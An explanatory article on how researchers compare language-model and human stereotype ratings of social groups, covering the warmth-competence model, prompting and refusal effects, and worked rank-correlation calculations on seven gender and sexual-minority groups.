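# Comparing language-model and human stereotype ratings: what a rank correlation across groups shows

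## Stereotype ratings and why models are compared with people

A stereotype is a belief about the attributes of a social group's members, "typically personality traits" (Yzerbyt, 2016). Stereotypes need not be hostile. Examples include the beliefs that women are caretakers and that men are independent leaders. In *Shrill Girls and Soy Boys*, a thesis on stereotypes in language models, Ostrow (2024) argues that even flattering stereotypes can hurt people who do not fit them, because they limit the individuals in a group to one set of characteristics.

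Psychologists often measure stereotypes by asking people to rate, on a fixed scale, how well a trait describes a named group. Each answer is a stereotype rating. A group mean is the average of all the ratings one group received on one dimension, such as friendliness or ability.

More recently, researchers have put the same questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to produce text from very large collections of human writing. The models also give numerical ratings, so each group has one mean from people and one from a model, and researchers can measure how closely the two sets of means agree.

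### The stereotype content model

Many of these comparisons use questions from the stereotype content model, which Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002) built on two dimensions in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*. Warmth is how well-intentioned people think a group is, and competence is how capable they think it is. The model uses these dimensions because someone who meets a stranger wants to know what the stranger intends and whether the stranger can carry it out.

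Social psychologists had typically treated prejudice as uniform dislike. Fiske and colleagues argued that many stereotypes are mixed, high on one dimension and low on the other, and that each combination evokes its own emotion. In one of their studies, 148 Massachusetts undergraduates rated 25 groups from 1 to 5. A cluster analysis, which puts groups with similar mean ratings together, found all four combinations of high and low. Each mean below is for the whole cluster that contains the example group.

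| Combination | Example group | Emotion | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High warmth, high competence | Middle-class people | Admiration | 3.79 | 3.78 |
| High warmth, low competence | Elderly people | Pity | 3.73 | 2.28 |
| Low warmth, high competence | Rich people | Envy | 3.23 | 4.29 |
| Low warmth, low competence | Welfare recipients | Contempt | 2.42 | 1.97 |

"High" and "low" are relative here. The cluster that includes rich people has a mean warmth of 3.23, above the midpoint of the scale, but counts as low in warmth because the same groups scored a full point higher on competence. A fifth cluster of seven groups, including blue-collar workers, Muslims and young people, scored about 3.15 on both dimensions and fits none of the four descriptions.

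The theory also predicts that groups people see as high in status will get high competence ratings, and that groups people see as competing with them for resources will get low warmth ratings. Both predictions held across groups, but the one about status held much more strongly.

Survey respondents were asked, "As viewed by society, how sincere are members of this group?", with other traits in place of "sincere". In the instructions, they read that the researchers were "not interested in your personal beliefs" and wanted to know how respondents thought others saw the group. Fiske and colleagues used this societal-view question to make respondents less anxious about looking prejudiced, and because they were studying shared cultural stereotypes. A low mean competence rating therefore shows that respondents think society sees the group as low in competence, whether or not they see it that way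 themselves.

A group mean also summarizes many answers. In the first of the 2002 studies, 73 students rated 23 groups on four warmth traits (tolerant, warm, good-natured, sincere) and five competence traits (competent, confident, independent, competitive, intelligent). Each group's warmth mean averages up to 292 ratings, and the whole warmth column has 23 numbers, one per group.

Averaging on this scale removes most of the disagreement between respondents, so correlations between averages are high. The students' status and competence ratings correlated at 0.98 across the 23 group means. When Fiske and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each student and averaged the results, it was 0.83. In a sample of 38 non-students, the two figures were 0.97 and 0.64. Nearly all comparisons between models and people correlate averages, the method that produces the higher coefficients.

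The main alternative to the warmth-competence model is the agency-beliefs-communion (ABC) model. In *The ABC of Stereotypes About Groups*, Koch, Imhoff and colleagues (2016) objected that respondents who are asked only about warmth and competence cannot reveal any other dimension. They let people name social groups freely and then judge how different the groups were from one another, without telling them in what respect. Across seven studies with 4,451 participants, people distinguished groups first by agency, meaning power and socio-economic success, and then by beliefs, from conservative to progressive. Communion, which is close to warmth, did not appear as a separate dimension. Instead, people saw groups near the middle on agency and beliefs as the most communal. A later review, *Dimensions of Stereotypes About Groups*, keeps parts of both models. It splits warmth into morality and friendliness,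 and competence into ability and assertiveness, and adds status and beliefs.

### Two columns of group means

The data for a comparison have the same structure whichever model supplies the traits. The table below has one row per group and covers one dimension, warmth. The figures are invented to show the layout.

| Group | Human group mean | Model group mean |
|---|---|---|
| Elderly people | 3.7 | 4.2 |
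| Middle-class people | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Students | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Blue-collar workers | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Rich people | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Welfare recipients | 2.4 | 3.4 |

A correlation between the two columns measures how strongly groups with higher human means tend to have higher model means. A rank correlation uses only the order of the groups, and ranges from -1 for exactly opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

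Every model mean in this table is 0.3 to 1.0 points higher than the human mean beside it. The groups are in nearly the same order, except that middle-class people and students have swapped places, as have rich people and welfare recipients. The two swaps lower the rank correlation, but the overall rise in ratings does not affect it.

Published comparisons can cover only a few groups. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (Ostrow and Lopez, 2025) compared seven. The mean human ratings fell between 2 and 4 and the mean model ratings between 3 and 4, so the models' ratings were more favourable overall and closer together.

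### Three reasons for the comparison

Researchers compare model and human stereotype ratings to check that the rating task works on a model at all, to detect human stereotypes in a model, or to use a model in place of survey respondents. The calculation may be the same in all three cases, but the agreement needed differs.

A model's rating may have little to do with the group being rated. The model might output 4 almost regardless of the name in the prompt, or its answer might depend on the wording (the next section covers prompts and refusals to answer). One way to check is to test groups whose ratings by people are already known. *STEREOMAP* (Jeoung, Ge and Diesner, 2023) adapted the 2002 survey for Bard, text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5, and sorted the groups into five clusters, as in the human study. All three models put elderly people in a cluster with more warmth than competence. Bard and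 GPT-3.5 put Asians, Jews and rich people in one with more competence than warmth. These placements match the human data.

Other groups changed clusters. In the 2002 human ratings, men shared a cluster with professionals and rich people, and the cluster's mean competence was 4.29. In text-davinci-003's ratings, men shared a cluster with disabled people, poor people and young people, and its mean competence was 3.02.

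For this purpose, rough agreement on the order of the groups, or on which groups belong together, is enough. It would not matter if a model's ratings were all half a point higher than people's. A poor match is hard to interpret, because either the questions failed or the model has not picked up the stereotypes.

In *Theory-Grounded Measurement of U.S. Social Stereotypes in English Language Models*, Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues (2022) used human ratings to choose between ways of measuring stereotypes in language models. They studied BERT and RoBERTa, older models that fill in a missing word and do not answer survey questions, so they had to calculate the strength of the link between a group and a trait from the models' internals. They compared several such measures, including a new one, with American respondents' ratings on the sixteen trait pairs of the ABC model. Their new measure matched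 the human ratings best, though agreement was generally only moderate.

Researchers can use the correlation between model and human ratings to test whether their questions bring out stereotypes, if they assume the model has absorbed them from people. They can also use it to test whether the model has absorbed those stereotypes, but then they must assume the questions work. A single coefficient cannot establish both. If a researcher chooses a measure because its results agree with people's ratings, that agreement is no longer independent evidence that the model shares people's stereotypes.

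Ostrow and Lopez accept the validation in *STEREOMAP* as given and look for stereotypes of sexual and gender minorities. The older surveys were little help as a source of human ratings for comparison because they didn't cover nonbinary people, lesbians, bisexual people or heterosexual people, so Ostrow and Lopez surveyed 97 people themselves.

Detecting stereotypes with a model requires it to agree with people about particular groups. If people place nonbinary people near the bottom on both warmth and competence, the model should too. A rank correlation across all the groups can stay fairly high even when the model misplaces the one group under study. Nonbinary people, women, heterosexual people and men took the same relative positions in the ratings from people, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2. In Gemini 1.5's ratings, by contrast, warmth and competence had a nearly inverse relation.

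Researchers sometimes look for a human-like pattern without comparing the model with human ratings. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) covers six current models and 34 regional identities. In every model, regions with higher warmth scores tended to have lower competence scores. The rank correlations ranged from -0.56 for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite to -0.16 for GPT-5.4, the only one that was not statistically significant. This pattern resembles the mixed stereotypes that Fiske and colleagues described. But each coefficient compares a model's warmth scores with its own competence scores, so a model could show a clear trade-off and still put the wrong regions at each end.

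The most demanding use of a language model is to replace survey respondents. A researcher who does this needs to know whether a group's mean is above the midpoint, whether two groups are 0.2 or 1.2 points apart, and how much respondents differ. The groups' rank order alone doesn't show any of this. In the invented table, people rate welfare recipients and rich people below the midpoint of 3 on warmth, while the model rates both above it. A researcher who had only the model's ratings would report that society sees all six groups as fairly warm.

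A model could match the human group means perfectly and still not reproduce how individual respondents rate the groups. In the 2002 data, the students' group means showed that the more a group seemed to compete for resources, the less warm it was rated. When Fiske and colleagues looked at the students one at a time, they found two subsets. For 52 students, the correlation between competition and warmth centred on -0.46, in line with the theory, while for another 20 it was slightly positive, around 0.13. The researchers suspected that some of the 20 had hurried through the questionnaire and rated certain groups favourably on everything. Group means don't show this split, but a model standing in for the respondents would have to reproduce it.

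Results from recent models suggest the same caution. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) compares 34 language models' ratings of personal profiles with people's ratings. The averaged model ratings ranked the profiles in much the same order as the human ratings, but the models separated attractive from unattractive profiles more sharply. The paper recommends using models alongside human participants rather than as replacements, especially where social identity and lived experience matter.

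## How a language model is asked to rate social groups

Ostrow and Lopez asked people and language models about seven groups: women, men, nonbinary people, gay men, lesbians, bisexual people and heterosexual people. Their study shows each step from the prompt (the text a researcher sends to a model) to the group mean. They ran it in August 2024 on GPT-3.5-turbo, Gemini-1.5-flash and a small version of LLaMA 2. All three models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but researchers still use a similar procedure. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, which covers models such as GPT-5.4, also averages trait ratings, with four per dimension.

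The 97 human participants came from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. About 79% were aged 16 to 35, 54% were women and 43% were men. For each group, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well a trait describes the group in society's view, picked the most fitting trait from a list, and added keywords of their own. The group means use only the ratings.

### From prompt to group mean

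The main rating prompt, taken from *STEREOMAP*, is a question about how society views one group on one trait. It requests a rating from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), followed by reasons given as three keywords with descriptions. In Ostrow's thesis, a sample answer from GPT-3.5 begins with the stereotype rating, "Rating: 2", and then explains the keywords tolerance, acceptance and lack of understanding.

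The models rated each group on 22 traits, eleven for warmth and eleven for competence. Ostrow and Lopez ran the main prompt ten times for each trait and group. If a model never refuses, this gives 1,540 answers, and each group's mean for warmth or competence averages 110 ratings. They also used a second prompt that lists all the traits at once, and combined the results, because small differences in wording can change a model's answers.

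Gemini refused the main prompt so often that Ostrow ran two alternative prompts twenty times per group to collect enough ratings. In one of them, the model has to choose a trait from the list and then rate it. This probably raises the ratings, since a model will tend to choose a trait that fits the group. Gemini's mean ratings therefore come from a different mix of prompts than the other two models' means.

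Ostrow and Lopez say the prompt requests reasons because models often do better on reasoning tasks if they write out intermediate steps before answering. In the sample answer, however, the rating comes first. A language model writes from left to right, so reasons that follow a rating cannot have influenced it, although the request for them is part of the prompt and may still have some effect. *STEREOMAP* also has a longer prompt that puts keywords and reasons before the ratings, so that they can influence the ratings.

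Jeoung and colleagues tested how much the prompt's instructions matter by removing the step-by-step request, the other instructions, or both. When they repeated a single prompt, the standard deviation of a group's scores averaged 3 to 5% of the mean. It averaged about 9% between the chosen prompt and the altered ones, which they regard as high consistency. For a group with a mean of 3, that is about 0.28 of a point. Some of the seven groups in Ostrow and Lopez's data are only 0.1 apart, so a change of this size could reverse their order unless it moved every group's score the same way.

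Temperature controls how often a model picks a less probable next word. At zero, the model nearly always picks the most probable word, so ten runs give much the same answer. A group that the model would rate 3 slightly more often than 4 then gets a 3 nearly every time. At higher temperatures both ratings appear, and the average falls between them. Ostrow and Lopez used 0.9 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini, whose ratings changed little with temperature, and 0.6 for LLaMA 2, which produced text unrelated to the prompt at higher values.

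Repeating a prompt averages out random variation in the answers, but not errors that recur in every run. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) compares models' estimates of survey results with the real results. When the researchers ran the same 961 questions twice, the errors in the two runs correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 for four recent models, including GPT-6-astra and Claude-Fable-5.2. Averaging the two runs improved on the better run by only 1 to 3%.

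A warmth score is a mean that weights words such as "tolerant" and "nurturing" equally, so its validity depends on which words are on the list. Later psychological research has partly supported and partly questioned the older lists. Ostrow and Lopez therefore re-analysed their ratings using only the words that Halkias and Diamantopoulos (2020) had found to be strongly valid. The relation between human and model ratings and the overall pattern changed little, so a few poor words are unlikely to explain the results.

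A rating is easy to extract from an answer that contains "Rating: 2", but LLaMA 2's answers varied widely in length and sometimes only repeated the prompt. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) compares other methods, such as restricting what the model can write or reading the probability it gives to each option. Ostrow tried the probability method with LLaMA 2, using sentences such as "[Group] are more [trait] than others". Warmth words were more probable than competence words for all seven groups, even for men, whom the model rated higher on competence in its written answers. Ostrow could not explain the discrepancy.

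### How the human survey differed

The people and the models did not do exactly the same task.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Traits | A subset, to keep the survey short | Eleven per dimension |
| Repetition | One rating question per group for each person | Ten runs per trait and group, with the main prompt |
| Reasons | No request for reasons | Three keywords with descriptions |
| Choosing one trait | Ten favourable traits and their opposites | Favourable traits only |

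The difference in traits affects the group means. If a model rates women much higher on "nurturing" than on "tolerant", and people rate only "tolerant", the two warmth means will differ even if the model and the people agree on every trait they share. The re-analysis makes a large effect of this kind less likely, but doesn't rule it out as giving the model and the people the same list would.

The people and the models rated groups only on favourable traits, partly because Fiske and colleagues had done so in 2002 and partly because the models often refused to rate groups on unfavourable traits in pilot tests. A rating of 2 for "warm" may therefore mean that society sees a group as cold, or just that warmth isn't what comes to mind. Using only favourable traits also makes it impossible to tell a good opinion of a group from a habit of giving high numbers. If the list had also included "cold",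 scored in reverse, this habit would have raised the "warm" score and lowered the reversed "cold" score, so its effect would have largely cancelled out when the two were combined.

When asked which trait best fit a group, people could choose "cold" or "incompetent", and they chose negative words most often for nonbinary people. The models' list of traits did not include these negative options.

### Refusals are missing ratings

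Ostrow and Lopez counted an answer as a refusal if it contained no score or only repeated the prompt. Many refusals included an apology and an explanation of the harm stereotypes do. Gemini has a separate safety filter, which blocked about a third of their prompts in pilot tests. They turned it off after finding that doing so barely changed the answers to prompts it had let through. GPT-3.5 never refused a survey question.

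If a model's refusals are unrelated to the ratings it would have given, they only make the group's mean rating less precise. But a model may refuse mainly when it would have given a low rating, which raises the mean. Suppose that in ten runs it would rate a group 2 five times and 4 five times, for a mean of 3. If it refuses in four of the runs that would have given a 2, the mean of the other six is 3.67. If it refuses less often for other groups, the order of the groups can change too.

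Refusal rates differ between groups, sometimes widely. Jeoung and colleagues found that Bard refused almost every question about "Poor Blacks". The ten groups it refused most often also included poor whites, welfare recipients and Muslims. In contrast, text-davinci-003's highest refusal rate was 5%, for young people. A mean rating of poor Black people from Bard would therefore be based on only the few questions it answered.

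In Ostrow's data, Gemini and LLaMA 2 refused prompts about men least often and prompts about heterosexual people most often. Prompts about bisexual people had the second-lowest refusal rate, although the models gave this group low scores, so refusals did not simply follow negative stereotypes. Refusals depended more on the type of prompt than on the group. LLaMA 2 usually answered the main rating prompt, but refused to choose a trait from a list so often that Ostrow and Lopez left the model out of those results. The refusal rates don't show whether the missing ratings for a particular group would have been lower than the ones the researchers collected.

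### Wording, option order and scale format

People's answers to survey questions depend on how the questions are asked. Language models also react to changes in a question that make no difference to people. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) tested nine models with such changes, and all nine gave significantly different answers.

Wording alone can change a model's answers. *The Generation Gap* (2024) put World Values Survey questions to models in eight wordings and got inconsistent answers to 56.3% of the questions. Most of the differences were small. For 95.5% of the questions, more than half of the answers fell on one option or those next to it. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) used 6 to 20 paraphrases of each question and found that answers could change with the capitalisation of "God" or the spelling of "organisation". Scale labels also affected the answers, with models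 choosing "somewhat important" more often than "moderately important".

The order of the options can matter much more. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) asked models 360 questions about short scenes with a male and a female character, for example which of the two is bad at maths. The options were the male character, the female character and "undetermined". In half of the questions, the scene gave too little information to decide. On those, a score of +100 means the model always chose the stereotyped answer, and -100 means it always chose the opposite. When the characters had labels such as "man" and "woman" instead of names, Mistral-7B scored +7.4 with the options in the order undetermined, male, female, and +30.7 with the order male, undetermined, female.

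Merzlyakova and colleagues also turned the questions into statements to rate on scales with 2 to 10 points, and into open questions with no options. Of the three models they tested, Mistral-7B was the most biased with fixed options and the least biased with open questions. The length and direction of the rating scale changed how the answers were distributed but had no systematic effect on the bias scores, which is mildly reassuring for studies that use a 1-to-5 scale. But all three models were small, and larger ones may be more or less sensitive to such changes.

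In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale did move the average answer to a question, by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to 0.8 of a point on a scale from 1 to 5. This model was smaller still, which may be why the effect was so large. To deal with the effect, the researchers reversed the scale in half of the runs and averaged the answers across all runs. Ostrow and Lopez's rating prompts always run from "not at all" to "extremely", so their group means still include any effect of direction.

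Changing the format can alter a rank correlation only if it affects the ratings of some groups more than others. These experiments used attitude questions and short scenes instead of trait ratings, so they don't show whether a format change would affect groups unevenly in ratings of warmth and competence.

### Why runs are not respondents

Although ten runs of a model look like ten respondents in a table of results, the runs differ because of one model's random word choices, whereas respondents differ because they have different lives and opinions. A researcher can also change how much the runs vary by changing the temperature. As Merzlyakova and colleagues point out, this limits any comparison with the variation between people.

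Repeated runs of a model usually vary much less than people do. *CogGym* (2026) compares models with human participants on psychological tasks. At a temperature of 1.0, GPT-5.2 showed 72% of the human variability, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38%, Gemma 4 14% and Claude Opus 10%. Even models that matched the human average reasonably well varied less than people did. Increasing the number of runs from 5 to 50 did not noticeably improve Gemma 4's match with the human data.

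In Ostrow's figures, the standard deviation of GPT-3.5's ratings averaged 0.58 of a point for the warmth of gay men, but only 0.10 for the competence of bisexual people. The model gave nearly the same competence ratings each time, which does not mean that people agree about how society sees bisexual people.

Some researchers try to restore the missing variation by describing a different person in each prompt. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) created 14,000 simulated respondents, each based on a real participant in the European Social Survey. When they repeated the prompts with GPT-5-mini, its answers varied between runs only about 12% as much as answers vary among real people with the same recorded characteristics.

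Such descriptions do not reliably improve averages either. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* measures a model's accuracy as the number of real respondents it is worth. Claude-Fable-5.2 was worth 23.2 respondents when it estimated the survey result directly and 22.0 when the researchers averaged its answers as sixteen simulated people. For GPT-6.1-sol, the figure fell from 20.3 to 16.0.

The difference between runs and respondents also affects how a researcher should read a margin of error. More runs can make one model's average answer to one prompt as precise as the researcher likes, but that precision covers only that model and prompt, and another wording could still give a different mean. The human group mean becomes more precise only when more people answer.

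## Calculating a rank correlation across groups

Researchers mostly use Pearson's r, Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau to summarize how closely the two columns of group means agree. All three run from -1 to 1, but they use different amounts of the information in the columns, so they can give quite different values for the same data.

This example uses the competence means in Ostrow's thesis because they cover only seven groups, so the arithmetic is easy to follow by hand. An appendix lists the survey participants' mean for each group and how far each model's mean lies above or below it. Adding the two gives the GPT-3.5 means below, which match a separate table in the thesis. The correlations that follow are new calculations from these figures.

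| Group | Human mean | GPT-3.5 mean | Human rank | GPT-3.5 rank | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 3.95 | 3.90 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Heterosexual people | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Lesbians | 3.13 | 3.19 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Gay men | 2.98 | 3.10 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Bisexual people | 2.82 | 2.98 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Women | 2.62 | 3.23 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Nonbinary people | 2.27 | 2.84 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

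### Pearson's r

Pearson's r measures how close the pairs of means come to lying on a straight line. If x is a group's human mean, y is its model mean, and a bar marks the average over all the groups, then

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

The top line multiplies each group's distance from the human average by its distance from the model average, then adds up the products. The average of the seven means is 3.07 for people and 3.29 for GPT-3.5. Men are 0.88 above the human average and 0.61 above the model average, so their product is 0.54. Women are 0.45 below the human average but only 0.06 below the model average, so their product is 0.03. The seven products sum to 1.32. The bottom line, which keeps the result between -1 and 1, is 1.41, and r is 0.93.

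If a model rated every group half a point higher, its average would rise by the same amount, leaving the distances from the average unchanged. If it doubled all the distances, the top and bottom of the fraction would both double, leaving r unchanged. So r depends only on the relative sizes of the gaps between groups, not on the level or spread of the ratings. The differences it leaves out can be large. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), two models whose essay scores correlated equally well with human scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays.

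Groups far from the average affect r most. Men, heterosexual people and nonbinary people account for about nine-tenths of the 1.32, so r can stay high even if a model reorders the groups in the middle. Here, GPT-3.5 moved women from well below the average to almost exactly on it, and r is still 0.93.

### Spearman's rho

Spearman's rho is Pearson's r calculated on ranks instead of the means themselves. When no two groups tie, there is a shortcut, in which d is the difference between a group's two ranks and n is the number of groups:

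$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

For GPT-3.5 the squared differences sum to 12, so rho is 1 - 72/336, or 0.79. Women account for 9 of the 12, because people rank them sixth for competence and GPT-3.5 ranks them third. This moves lesbians, gay men and bisexual people down one place each.

Rho keeps the order of the groups but discards the level of the ratings, their spread, and the relative sizes of the gaps between groups. In the human ratings, heterosexual people are 0.23 below men and 0.59 above lesbians, but rho counts each gap as one place. This makes rho more sensitive than r to the misplacement of women. It also makes rho sensitive to differences that may mean nothing, such as the 0.04 that puts women above lesbians in GPT-3.5's ratings.

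Ranking the group means only partly solves the problem that the steps of a rating scale may not be equal. Respondents might, for example, see a larger difference between 1 and 2 for "competent" than between 3 and 4. Rho does not need to treat these steps as equal, as Pearson's r does, but the group means already treat them as equal because they are averages of the raw numbers.

### Kendall's tau

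Kendall's tau compares the groups two at a time. A pair is concordant if people and the model put its two groups in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. With C concordant and D discordant pairs, and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Seven groups make 21 pairs. GPT-3.5's ratings and people's ratings put 18 of these pairs in the same order. The three exceptions are women paired with lesbians, gay men and bisexual people. Tau is therefore (18 − 3)/21, or 0.71. Tau has a more direct interpretation than rho because it corresponds to the chance that both sets of ratings put a randomly chosen pair in the same order, which here is 18/21, or 86%.

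Tau discards the same information as rho, and it reflects how far a group has moved only through the number of pairs reversed. If GPT-3.5 had instead swapped three separate pairs of neighbours, so that six groups each moved one place, there would still be three discordant pairs and tau would still be 0.71, but the squared differences would sum to 6 and rho would be 0.89. Rho falls more for one large misplacement than for several small ones, which is an advantage if the concern is that a model gets one particular group badly wrong.

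Tau is usually closer to zero than the other two coefficients. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Kendall coefficient of rank correlation*, if two quantities follow a joint normal distribution, the expected tau is 2/π times the arcsine of their Pearson correlation. A Pearson correlation of 0.8 then corresponds to a tau of about 0.59, so a tau of 0.6 in one study and an r of 0.8 in another do not show that the second study's model agrees better with people.

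### Ties

Two groups tie when they have the same mean. To calculate rho, a researcher gives each the average of the places they occupy. If two groups share first and second place, both get rank 1.5.

Ties are very common among a model's individual ratings, because models tend to give the same few values, especially whole and round numbers. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three models score 15,406 chatbot answers in several formats. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible values, and between 75% and almost 100% of its scores were multiples of five. Two answers picked at random got the same score 10 to 14% of the time on this scale, and 24 to 30% of the time on a scale from 1 to 5. The longer scale therefore separated the answers better than the shorter one, but by much less than its 101 possible values would suggest.

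Ties can also hide a preference. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) used pairs of answers in which one was known to be preferred. Rating from 1 to 5, Llama 70B gave the preferred answer a higher score in 50.1% of pairs and an equal or higher score in 92.6%, so it gave both answers the same score in 42.5%.

These experiments cover ratings of text rather than social groups, but stereotype ratings use the same kind of scale. Averaging breaks most of the ties. Each of Ostrow's group means combines many ratings, and an average of 110 whole numbers can take hundreds of values. Averaging breaks few ties in a study that asks about one trait at a temperature of zero. If its runs are identical, thirty groups will share at most five values.

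In LLaMA 2's competence ratings, men and heterosexual people tie for the highest mean (3.55), followed by women (3.24), lesbians (3.19), gay men (3.14), nonbinary people (3.05) and bisexual people (3.04). The thesis's other table gives women 3.26, which still places them third. The tied groups each get a rank of 1.5, and the squared rank differences sum to 16.5. The shortcut formula, which is exact only without ties, gives 0.705, while Pearson's r on the ranks gives 0.703. This difference is trivial with one tie but grows with the number of ties.

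Rounding may have produced this tie. If the unrounded mean is higher for men, rho would be 0.71, and if it is higher for heterosexual people, rho would be 0.68. The order of the bottom two groups affects rho more. The thesis's two tables differ by 0.02 for women, and raising bisexual people's mean by that amount would put them above nonbinary people and increase rho to 0.77.

Kendall's tau has several versions that treat ties differently. Tau-a uses the formula above and counts a tied pair as neither concordant nor discordant, but leaves it in the total. Tau-b reduces the denominator instead:

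$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T)(C + D + U)}}$$

T is the number of pairs tied only in the human means, and U is the number tied only in the model's means. LLaMA 2 has 16 concordant pairs, four discordant pairs and one pair tied only in the model's means. Tau-a is 12/21, or 0.57, and tau-b is 0.59.

When there are many ties, the choice between tau-a and tau-b can reverse a conclusion. Gondara and colleagues give the example of three answers with a known order and a model that can only accept or reject each one. If it accepts the best two and rejects the third, tau-a is 0.67 and tau-b is 0.82, although the model has not separated the best answer from the second-best. In their data, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a higher average tau-b with the reference scores when it could only accept or reject (0.55) than when it gave scores from 0 to 100 (0.52), but its tau-a was lower (0.22 against 0.38).

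SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, calculates tau-b by default and has no option for tau-a. A study that used its standard function and reports just "Kendall's tau" is therefore reporting tau-b. For stereotype ratings, tau-b can overstate how well a model matches people if the model gives many groups the same score. When people rate two groups clearly differently and the model rates them the same, the model has failed to reproduce a difference, and this lowers tau-a. Reporting the number of ties lets readers judge how much this matters.

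If a model gives every group the same mean rating on a trait, r, rho and tau-b are undefined because their denominators are zero. This can distort an average over several traits, because software that drops undefined coefficients without warning leaves out the traits on which the model failed to distinguish between groups.

### Three models on competence

Gemini 1.5 rated men highest on competence (mean 3.92), followed by heterosexual people (3.50), lesbians (3.16), gay men (3.05), bisexual people (2.96), nonbinary people (2.92) and women (2.85). The human order is the same except that the bottom two groups are swapped. The squared rank differences therefore sum to 2, and 20 of the 21 pairs of groups are in the same order in both sets of ratings.

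| Model | Pearson's r | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini have the same r to two decimals but very different rank correlations. Both get the groups far from the average roughly right, which is most of what r measures. They differ in where they put women, and the rank correlations pick this up. (How far a coefficient based on seven groups can be trusted is a matter for the next section.)

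Gemini is the closest of the three models to people by either rank correlation, yet Ostrow, and later Ostrow and Lopez, called it the most divergent. Both can be true because Gemini differed from people mainly in warmth. According to Ostrow, heterosexual people had the second-highest warmth score in the survey but the second-lowest in Gemini's ratings, while Gemini ranked nonbinary and bisexual people much higher than the survey respondents did. Ostrow and Lopez also considered the traits and keywords the models chose. A reader who saw only the competence correlation would pick Gemini as the best match and miss all of this.

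Ranks can also exaggerate a difference. Ostrow suggests that Gemini's low competence score for women might amplify the human stereotype. Women rank last in Gemini's ratings and second-last in the human survey. But Gemini's mean for women is 0.23 higher than the survey's, and it is closer to the average for the seven groups (0.34 below, compared with 0.45 below in the survey). Gemini's competence ratings therefore reproduce the stereotype of women without strengthening it. Women come last only because Gemini's mean for nonbinary people exceeds the survey's by even more.

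### Which ratings to pair

All the correlations so far are across groups on one dimension. Ostrow and Lopez calculated theirs this way too and described the agreement as strong for competence and moderate for warmth. A researcher with ratings of many groups on many traits could instead correlate across one group's traits, or across every combination of group and trait at once.

These choices can give contradictory answers. In the invented table below, each cell shows the mean rating from people, followed by the model's.

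| Group | Friendly | Capable | Tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 / 3.8 | 3.2 / 2.8 | 2.2 / 1.8 |
| B | 4.0 / 4.0 | 3.0 / 3.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 |
| C | 3.8 / 4.2 | 2.8 / 3.2 | 1.8 / 2.2 |

On every trait, people rate A highest and C lowest, and the model does the reverse, so rho across groups is -1. Within every group, both people and the model rate "friendly" highest and "tolerant" lowest, so rho across traits is 1. Across all nine cells, rho is 0.80 and r is 0.92. Reporting only the pooled correlation would therefore suggest close agreement, even though the model reverses the order of the groups.

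The pooled correlation is high because the ratings in both columns vary much more between traits than between groups, so the reversed order of the groups barely lowers it. If the ratings varied more between groups than between traits, a model that rated the groups in the same overall order as people do could get a high pooled correlation while getting every group's strengths and weaknesses wrong.

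Correlating across groups on one trait tests whether the model's ratings rank the groups as people do, for example on how capable or friendly they are. This is the relevant comparison for most questions about bias, because a stereotype can disadvantage a group by ranking it below others. Correlating across traits within one group tests whether the model's ratings rank the traits as people do for that group. For example, people think of gay men as more creative than assertive.

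A high correlation within one group is weak evidence unless it is specific to that group. People and models may both apply "friendly" more readily than "tolerant" to any group. One check is to correlate the model's ratings of one group with people's ratings of a different one. In the invented table, the model's ratings of A correlate perfectly with people's ratings of both A and C, so the agreement is not specific to either group.

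A pooled correlation is more informative if the researcher first subtracts each trait's average across the groups, separately for the human and model ratings. The resulting values show how far each group lies above or below that average. In the invented table, this changes the pooled rho from 0.80 to -1. Pooling also makes a study look larger than it is. Seven groups and 22 traits give 154 pairs of ratings, but these come from only seven groups, and ratings of the same group tend to rise and fall together.

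A correlation can depend heavily on which items are ranked together. Gondara and colleagues compared the models' scores with reference scores both across all the answers at once and among the answers to each prompt. In one format, a model compared the answers to a prompt in pairs, and each answer's score was its average result. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash used this format instead of ratings from 1 to 5, rho across all the answers fell from 0.69 to 0.28, but the average tau-a within prompts fell only from 0.34 to 0.30. The pairwise scores measure how well an answer did against others to the same prompt, so a mediocre answer among poor ones can score as high as an excellent answer among good ones. The same problem can arise with stereotype ratings if a prompt asks the model to compare a few groups with one another and the researcher then ranks groups from different prompts in a single list.

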